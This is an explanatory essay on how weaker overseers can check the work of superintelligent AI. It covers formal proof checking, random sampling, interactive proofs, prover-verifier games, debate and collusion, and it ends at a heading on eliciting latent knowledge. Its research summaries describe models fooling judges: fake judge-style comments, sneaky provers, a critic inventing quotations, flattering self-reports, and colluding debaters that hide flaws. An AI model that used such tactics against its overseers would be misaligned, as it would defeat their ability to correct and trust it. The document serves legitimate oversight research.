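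OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Anthropic found that success with Claude Code depended on how well users understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. Knowing a field reasonably well was almost as useful as mastering it. This suggests the ministry's banking experts could still improve an agent's work by choosing the problem and describing it well, even if none of them could write the code.

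AI agents already do too much work for people to practically read every step. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time a day. At the day's peak, more than two thirds of them typically had at least four agents running at once. At Anthropic, automatic monitors examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

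People at Anthropic still approve some of the steps that matter most. In one case the company describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval was a useful safeguard only if the engineer could tell a good repair from a bad one.

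## When a less capable person can check an answer

An engineer can test a repaired data pipeline by running it on yesterday's data, but an official who receives a 300-page bank rescue plan from a superintelligent adviser has no comparable way to check it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser's bias would do no harm if the adviser could prove what it said, so the harm a biased adviser can do depends largely on which answers people can check.

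A **checkable answer** is one that a less capable overseer can verify with the time and help available. An answer can be checkable for one overseer but not for another. If auditors need two weeks to confirm an estimate of the bank's losses, the estimate is checkable in a quiet month but not on the night of a bank run.

"Checking" can also mean several different things. Suppose the system tells the officials that an investment fund will pay 4 billion for the bank's loans. The officials may want to know four things:

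- **That the answer is correct.** The fund really will pay 4 billion.
- **Why it is correct.** The fund might own similar loans already, for example, and be able to collect on these cheaply.
- **That it answers the question they meant.** They wanted money the bank could keep, but the contract may let the fund return any loans that go bad.
- **What follows from acting on it.** A sale at that price might force other banks to write down their own loans.

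An answer can meet any one of these aims and fail the rest. In mathematics, for example, people can now be almost certain that an answer is correct without having any idea why.

### A proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it, and came without a conventional paper, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

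They could do this because a formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. It spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, or from a few standard axioms, by one of a fixed list of rules. The kernel doesn't need information about where the proof is heading or why anyone chose a step. If every step passes, the conclusion follows, and the kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

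Finding the proof took abilities that no human had shown in 167 years, but checking it took only routine work that a computer could do. People need to trust the kernel, not Claude, because the kernel would have accepted only valid steps even if Claude had made mistakes or tried to deceive everyone. Lean's creator, de Moura, stresses in *Lean* (2026) that the kernel is small and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

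Small programs can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, notes that Lean itself recently had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of them worked from a plain exported file, so any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't run.

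This checking doesn't take long. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the two proven checkers went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) ran six kernels on it for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all six accepted it.

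Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true for most people, who will never run a checker. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check without understanding the proof or trusting the company that produced it. A minister who takes a superintelligent adviser's word has no equivalent way to check it.

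### The part that people still have to read

A proof checker's kernel can verify that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, but somebody has to read the statement to check that it is the theorem people had in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis and the related results that Alpöge released with it, that means reading about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause.

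Even a short formal statement can contain a mistake. The hypothesis concerns a function that has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it an arbitrary one. The first formal statement of the hypothesis didn't exclude this point. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) acknowledge in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that if the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the mistake did no harm, and the current statement excludes the point.

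Xena gives a similar example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it accidentally allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake like that is fairly harmless, because nobody will produce a valid proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse, since a system could prove it, every checker would accept the proof, and people would believe the system had proved the theorem they wanted.

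Larger subjects also require more reading. In a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena reports never meeting anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Officials who wanted a formal guarantee that a rescue plan "protects depositors without doing undue harm elsewhere" would have to define everything in that phrase, and no library of definitions exists for it.

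OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts shows both the value and the limits of a proof checker. Fewer than half of the papers came with any Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. A human reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that did come with code, however, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code to mean that the main result had been verified would have been wrong about these papers.

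### Correct, but not understood

Mathematicians are much less satisfied on the second aim, knowing why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable account with the help of several AI systems. By November 22 it ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Alpöge himself suspects that most of the original proof is unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

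De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't understand or learn from shouldn't count as a proof. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way and anyone who needs it can rely on it. But understanding matters in practice, because someone who knows why an answer holds can tell when it stops holding. If a rescue plan works only because interest rates are falling, officials who know this will reconsider the plan when rates rise, while officials who know only that it was correct at first may keep following it.

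People can also come to understand an AI's answer later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, which human experts did work out how to explain. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to give more credit for explaining proofs and less for being first. The aim, in words McBurnett quotes, is for each result to be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

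Whether people can absorb what a superhuman system knows is partly an empirical question, and chess offers some evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four leading grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. They went about it as follows:

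1. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguish the continuations AlphaZero prefers from weaker ones it considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.
2. They dropped any concept that a weaker version of the network couldn't learn from examples, and any that was already common in human games.
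3. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that showed it strongly and turned them into puzzles.
4. The grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's own continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than they had at first. They worked out the concepts from the moves, without a verbal explanation.

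The result shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, at least when they are among the best in the world. It doesn't show how much they can learn, because the researchers kept only the concepts that were easiest to teach. The study had four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

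A ministry that tried the same thing would also struggle to tell whether its officials had learned anything. The study measured learning by agreement with AlphaZero, which makes sense because a stronger player's moves are nearly always better and anyone who doubts it can play the game out. If officials came to agree with their adviser more often, they might have learned something about banks or just started deferring to it, and agreement alone wouldn't show which.

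### From proofs to national strategies

Most questions that people would put to a superintelligent adviser have no kernel. They differ widely in what people can use instead.

| How people can check | Example | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| By computation | A proof, or whether a plan's payments add up | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| By experiment | Whether a new drug blocks its target | Rare harms, and harms that take years to appear |
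| Only by waiting for the outcome | Whether depositors come back after a rescue | Whether another plan would have worked better |
| Not at all | Whether a national strategy was the best one available | Nearly everything that matters about the choice |

A drug design belongs mostly in the second row. Chemists who could never have thought of the molecule can still make it, test it on cells and animals, and run trials on people. These tests work regardless of how the system came up with the molecule, but they have limits that a hostile designer could exploit. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such death, and a harm that starts after two years won't appear in a six-month trial.

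The bank rescue plan belongs in several rows. Software can confirm that its payments add up and stay within the law. Officials can telephone the fund that is supposed to buy the loans. But the ministry can learn whether depositors will believe the new guarantee only by trying it on real depositors, and by then the money has gone. Nobody will find out what would have happened under the plan the ministry rejected, or, if the bank survives, whether it would have survived without the rescue.

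A national strategy is even harder to check. Suppose the system advises a government to spend thirty years moving its economy from manufacturing to services. By the time the outcome is known, the people who made the decision will have retired, and many other things will have affected it. There is no second country on which to try the alternative, and people will disagree about whether the outcome was good. The government can still check parts of the advice, such as a forecast of next year's exports, and a system that got those wrong would deserve less trust. But getting them right would be fairly weak evidence that the thirty-year plan was sound.

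Waiting to see whether an answer was right works much better for questions that come up often. An oracle that forecasts every year whether each of 500 banks will fail builds up a record that people can score, although scoring is harder if the forecasts change the outcomes. A ministry may rescue only one large bank in a decade, so there would be little record for judging advice on rescues.

### Checking part of an answer

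Officials who can't check a whole plan can check randomly chosen parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call the goal "verifiability without transparency", meaning that people have reason to accept a claim without seeing how the system arrived at it. Their example is a conference schedule that must meet many requirements. If one requirement fails, an organiser who checks one at random has a known chance of finding the failure, however the system defends the schedule. The choice has to be random because a system that can predict the checks can put its mistakes elsewhere.

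Checking a random sample is a good way to expose careless work but a poor way to find a single planted flaw. Suppose a rescue plan contains 200 payments and an official checks 30 of them at random. If 20 payments are wrong, the official will miss them all only about 3% of the time, compared with 85% if just one is wrong.

More checks are not always better either, since people make mistakes when checking. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how often false claims are accepted and sound ones rejected, and note that each extra check gives a sound claim another chance to fail. If the official wrongly rejects 2% of correct payments, and the ministry rejects any plan that fails a single check, then with 30 checks it will reject a flawless plan about 45% of the time.

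A system's own summary of its work can mislead people who take the tempting shortcut of reading nothing else. Suppose a laboratory asks a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the model hasn't seen. The model falls well short, but its summary overstates the result. The laboratory can tell because it can run the new method, measure how well it works and compare it with the human one. A ministry reading a similarly flattering summary of a rescue plan would have nothing to compare it with. Officials who read only the summary would be misled whether the overstatement was dishonest or a mistake.

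### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2022 two well-known researchers disagreed about how far checking could go. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that people can't make a powerful AI safe to use by inspecting what it proposes. He was thinking of a plan big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, which he calls a "pivotal act". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If people could already devise such a plan, they could carry it out now. A plan worth getting from the AI is one that they couldn't have made.
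2. Such a plan depends on things the AI has worked out about the world that people don't know.
3. It takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which nobody fully understands.
4. People who lack the AI's knowledge therefore can't foresee all the plan's results by examining it.
5. The AI may be trying to fool them, and people couldn't rule out hidden effects even in a plan from a hostile human as clever as themselves.
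6. So no plan is both powerful enough to matter and safe to use once people have checked it.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the conclusion was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He expected AI systems to reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as AI safety research. He also expected them to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks that have quick feedback.

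The first two premises are about what people can produce, but the conclusion is about what they can check. People's inability to produce an answer doesn't imply that they can't check it. Nobody could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and then outsiders confirmed one within a day. This supports Christiano's view and is stronger evidence than anyone had in 2022.

However, it doesn't affect the third premise. A mathematician can check a theorem without predicting what people will do with it, but a rescue plan is correct only if depositors, creditors and foreign banks respond as the system expects. Even in mathematics, some results have consequences that must be predicted separately. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent AI results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on the problem behind elliptic-curve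 cryptography, which protects a lot of online banking. A mathematician could check whether that algorithm works, but the check wouldn't show whether publishing it was wise.

The fourth premise requires people to foresee all the results, which is a demanding standard that they don't meet when they use drugs, bridges and bank guarantees. They rely on tests, safety margins and the chance to correct mistakes, which is roughly what Christiano means by the experience of research and development. If relying on these is good enough for an AI's proposals too, many of them will pass.

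Much then depends on the fifth premise. Ordinary testing works well partly because designers want their products to pass honestly. Their mistakes fall in random places, so tests catch some of them. A superintelligent designer with other aims could choose a flaw precisely because no available test would find it, such as the drug harm that starts in the third year. Experience with honest engineers is weak evidence about that case. There is also no mathematical guarantee that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Guan and colleagues cite proofs that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that rely on a black box, such as a human judgement or an outside database, although it is possible for restricted kinds.

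Yudkowsky's argument looks strongest for a single, decisive plan from a system that may be hostile, and Christiano's for a long series of smaller contributions. They disagree partly because they expect AI to be useful in different ways. A finance ministry might face both situations. Over several years, it could ask the system for a better way to value property loans, test the method on failed banks whose records the system had never seen, and then move on to the design of deposit insurance. Its officials would understand more at every stage, and a bad method would do little harm. On the night of a bank run, however, they would have a 300-page plan that depends on how thousands of strangers will behave by morning. They could check the sums, telephone the buyers and sample the payments, but they could not check the parts on which the bank's survival depended.

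## Training systems to give answers that weaker judges can check

The officials couldn't check the most important parts of the rescue plan, but nobody had designed the system to produce plans they could check. Developers can train a system to write answers that a less capable judge can check, or have two systems look for faults in each other's answers. Both approaches draw on a branch of computer science that studies how a weak computer can detect false answers from a stronger one.

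### Questions the system cannot prepare for

In an **interactive proof**, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier picks its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however capable, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with some small, known probability.

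Freivalds' test, one of the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, is a random check for large tables of figures. Suppose the system reports how much each of 1,000 funds would lose in each of 1,000 scenarios. Each figure combines the fund's holdings of 1,000 kinds of loan with the loss on each kind, so redoing the table takes a billion multiplications. An official can instead toss a coin for each scenario and keep the scenarios that get heads. The official's computer adds up the losses on each kind of loan over those scenarios, uses these totals to calculate each fund's total loss, and compares the results with the system's own figures added up over the same scenarios. That takes a few million steps. If even one entry in the system's table is wrong, the comparison fails at least half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses, a wrong table has less than a one-in-a-million chance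 of passing. A more capable system can't improve these odds, because it has to hand over the table before the official tosses any coins.

In a longer exchange, a dishonest system could tailor each answer to the questions it has already heard. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the system's state and restoring it before each new question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Overseers can do this with an AI but not with a human witness. In one experiment, they verified computations that called a simple image classifier up to 67 million times, and the verifier typically needed only about 76 calls.

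The method works only if changing a small fraction of the consulted judgements would leave the result the same. A rescue that depends on whether one large creditor signs does not meet this condition. The guarantee also fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An oracle on an isolated machine could be prevented from doing this, but an agent that writes files and sends messages usually could not.

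Further assumptions fail when the verifier is a person. The classical verifier is a program that carries out every check correctly, but an official makes mistakes. An honest system may answer a fair question poorly, so a true claim fails the check. A claim such as "this plan is fair to small firms" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system replies, and nobody knows that chance for a question such as "is this assumption reasonable?"

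The limits that Zhang and colleagues prove allow for human error if someone can supply the error rates. Several small checks may then work when one big check doesn't. In an example with assumed figures for mental effort, five random checks of a table met their reliability targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. However, no people took part in their simulations. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

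### Training a model against a small checker

Freivalds' test suits tables of figures, but most written answers have no such test. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a checker instead. They first showed why one might be needed by training a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarding it only for right answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got slower and less accurate at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

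The researchers then trained two models against each other:

1. They divided problems with known answers into two sets, one for each model.
2. They trained a small model, the verifier, to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were right and that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and that the verifier scored highly.
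4. They trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions, and began another round.

The sneaky role gives the verifier practice on mistakes designed to fool it. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and its mistakes went from obvious nonsense to single slips, such as turning a phrase into the wrong equation. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had learned to write for a small model rather than for people. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, although that result came from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the same training also produces a model good at writing errors that hurried people miss.

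The helpful prover solved roughly 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the **legibility tax**. A ministry using such a system would get a slightly worse rescue plan, but one its officials could follow. Accepting a worse plan could be hard if the ministry had to negotiate with a bondholder whose system was trained only to be right, since the bondholder would have better plans.

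Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a pair in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to be right, then stopped training it. A separate translator rewrote the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, and earned reward only if it kept the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator, which could see the true answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers.

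| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both right and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers, so it is unknown whether people found the solutions clearer. They used small, old models, and the 22.3% figure probably exaggerates the tax. They point out that their single model had no chance to reason privately before writing its proof, which may have held it back.

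A translator also has to defend whatever answer it receives. As Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof, when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator, like the sneaky one, is trying to convince the verifier of a false answer. A translator can keep the solver's answer without keeping its reasons. If the ministry's system chose a buyer for the bank's loans because of some aim of its own, a translator could supply a respectable argument for the same buyer, and the officials' safety would depend on the verifier.

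The verifier also can't be too weak or too strong. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unclear solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Different settings might have fixed these problems, but the researchers suspected that no settings would work with a sufficiently weak verifier.

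### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed **debate** in 2018 for questions that can't be used to train a verifier because nobody knows the answers. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks a winner. Rewards in training are zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

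Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose one system tells the officials that the bank is solvent because its loans are worth 40 billion, and the other disagrees. The first breaks the total into ten regions, and the second names the region it disputes. They divide that region into ten towns, and so on. After six steps they have narrowed a million loans down to one, and an official can look up what that loan is worth.

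With ideal debaters, a fast, simple judge could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But as Guan and colleagues stress, this result assumes that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. If both want the officials to believe the bank is solvent, neither will point to the bad loan.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collecting 507 judgements across several versions of the experiment. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

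Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but people still became more confident. This result is useful for the ministry, whose officials would otherwise hear only one side, but it is modest because guessing would give 50%. Judging by the percentages, each group had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be chance.

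People did better when the researchers combined their separate answers. Votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group added no measurable improvement. Confident judgements were also more accurate. After a debate, 75% of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right, but these were little more than a quarter of the total.

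The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to below 48%. Many of these judges already knew the facts, so they had less to learn than the human participants. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large.

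Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up 16.5% of their right answers but only 8.6% of their wrong ones. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up 11.1% of their right answers and 27.8% of their wrong ones. If the ministry used AI judges to assist its officials, seven copies of one model would be a poor choice.

### When a second system helps

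Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one system proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

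The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one combination where debate failed, the judge had verified the solution in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but officials could easily slip into the same habit.

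Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument. A ministry short of time could therefore ask a second system for one critique of the rescue plan and spend the night checking whether the specific faults it lists are real.

Another proposal has models work together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the exact point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence on it, and revise their positions if persuaded. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that the two models had answered differently. With weak judges, the collaborative method led to the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate.

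One of the two models was right each time, so debate did about as well as tossing a coin to choose between them. Giving the judge each model's separate argument did better, with 57.0% accuracy. Always following the better model of each pair would have produced 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration did. Stronger judges, unlike weak ones, did slightly better with debate.

The collaborative method also leaves the judge very little to do. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judge kept formal authority but the models had real authority. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on the wrong answer. The method would help a ministry whose advisers make honest mistakes, but two misaligned advisers could agree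 on a plan that suited them both.

### Training systems to win

In all these debate experiments, the debaters were finished models instructed to argue. The original idea was to train systems through debate, so that they would learn to be honest because honesty wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. The judge had no access to the correct answers, and the training process did not use them.

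When the model faced the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. The judge approved more and more of the model's solutions while their accuracy fell.

The researchers then added a critic, trained at the same time and rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers. The model also kept most of this accuracy as training continued, which probably matters more than the extra two points because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

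The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials with no length limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, which swayed the judge. Limits of 150 words or fewer fixed this, but short limits also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the other side had misread the question. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable, but the replies contained accusations and text in capitals.

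A further experiment tested whether a critic can learn to tell a weak judge the truth. The researchers used the right answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it, but the critic learned slowly. So the truth does not automatically have an advantage with a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction on the debaters, a system trained by debate will by default learn to exploit the judge.

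### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Even an honest debater facing a fair judge may lose to an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Researchers call this the **obfuscated arguments problem**. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) cites an example about prime numbers, sketched below.

Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The opponent can know the argument is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But identifying the false assertion would mean finding the factor, which can take far too long for a number this large. The dishonest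 debater may not know where the flaw is either. If the judge asks the opponent to name the false assertion, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead. A 300-page rescue plan may have no such shortcut. The opposing system might be sure that the plan's total is too optimistic but unable to say which of a thousand small forecasts is wrong. The judge would then see a long list of plausible steps and an opponent that can't fault any of them, just as with a sound plan.

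Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that the opponent give a probability that each part is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater must then show that some of these probabilities are wrong. In the example, the opponent can say that each range has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing the factor. Over 1,000 ranges, that adds up to one expected error, which is enough to defeat the argument. The first debater can save it only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is. If the first debater repeats the trick by splitting a disputed part into 1,000 smaller ones, the opponent's estimate can be off by at most one in a million.

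They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing effort as a dishonest one, but the proof needs a stability condition, which roughly means that a sound conclusion must still hold when the estimates change slightly. The 1,000-range argument fails this condition even for a number that is prime, because lowering each estimate from 100% to 99.9% changes the verdict. An honest debater would need an argument less sensitive to such changes. This might be a reasonable requirement for the ministry, since a rescue that works only if 1,000 forecasts all come true is a bad plan anyway. But for some true answers, nobody may be able to find an argument that meets the condition.

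### How much the gap matters

Most of these experiments used one or two gaps in ability between judge and debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap. They had language models of varying ability play games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to win about one game in eleven. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

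| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figures fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. They already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps narrow the gap between each model and the one it oversees, but every step has to succeed. If each step works 95% of the time, a chain of ten works about 60% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American aircraft must have fewer than one fatal failure in 100,000 hours of flight.

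Debate did best partly because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that pattern continued, overseers could keep up with more capable debaters by improving the judge. But the pattern comes from 2025 models answering quiz questions. It also depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

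That warning seems to be the biggest obstacle to applying these results to a superintelligence. In the experiments, the debaters opposed each other because researchers had told or trained them to. Two copies of one misaligned superintelligence might share an aim that mattered more to them than winning. They could argue over the price of the bank's loans while both keeping quiet about a clause that gives them control of the payment network. Using systems from different developers would make such collusion harder, though not impossible.

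Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to override than an aim a system acquired in training.

The gaps in ability between judges and models were also small. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, while the model trained by debate solved 75%. An official would presumably be much further behind a superintelligence. Carro and colleagues' human judges probably faced a wider gap, but their questions were about single facts and needed little reasoning. In nearly every test, the researchers knew the right answer and so could measure success. A government choosing a thirty-year strategy would not know the right answer, and it would find it harder to tell a persuasive case from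 a sound one.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the small gaps may be realistic because developers may use each generation of AI to judge the next, so that no judge has to assess a system far more capable than itself. The experiments would then be directly relevant to each step, though an error at one step could pass to every later one. People would still have to decide whether to trust the last judge, which would be roughly as far above them as the system it was judging.

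The evidence supports practical measures for an adviser slightly more capable than a human, such as a separately built critic and officials who check its claims and vote independently. It supports much less for a superintelligence. Even when debate works, the judge learns only which of two cases is better, and both systems may have information about the bank that neither has any reason to mention.

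## Whether an answer says what the system believes

Suppose two systems debate the rescue plan, and both have worked out that the bank's largest borrower forged its accounts. If neither gains anything by mentioning the forgery, the officials won't learn of it from the debate. They could ask one of the systems directly whether the accounts are genuine. But they can't check the answer against the facts, so they need some other reason to think the answer matches what the system has worked out.

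The forgery is an example of **latent knowledge**, something a system has worked out about the world that its overseers cannot observe for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem of training a system to report it.

### The diamond and the camera

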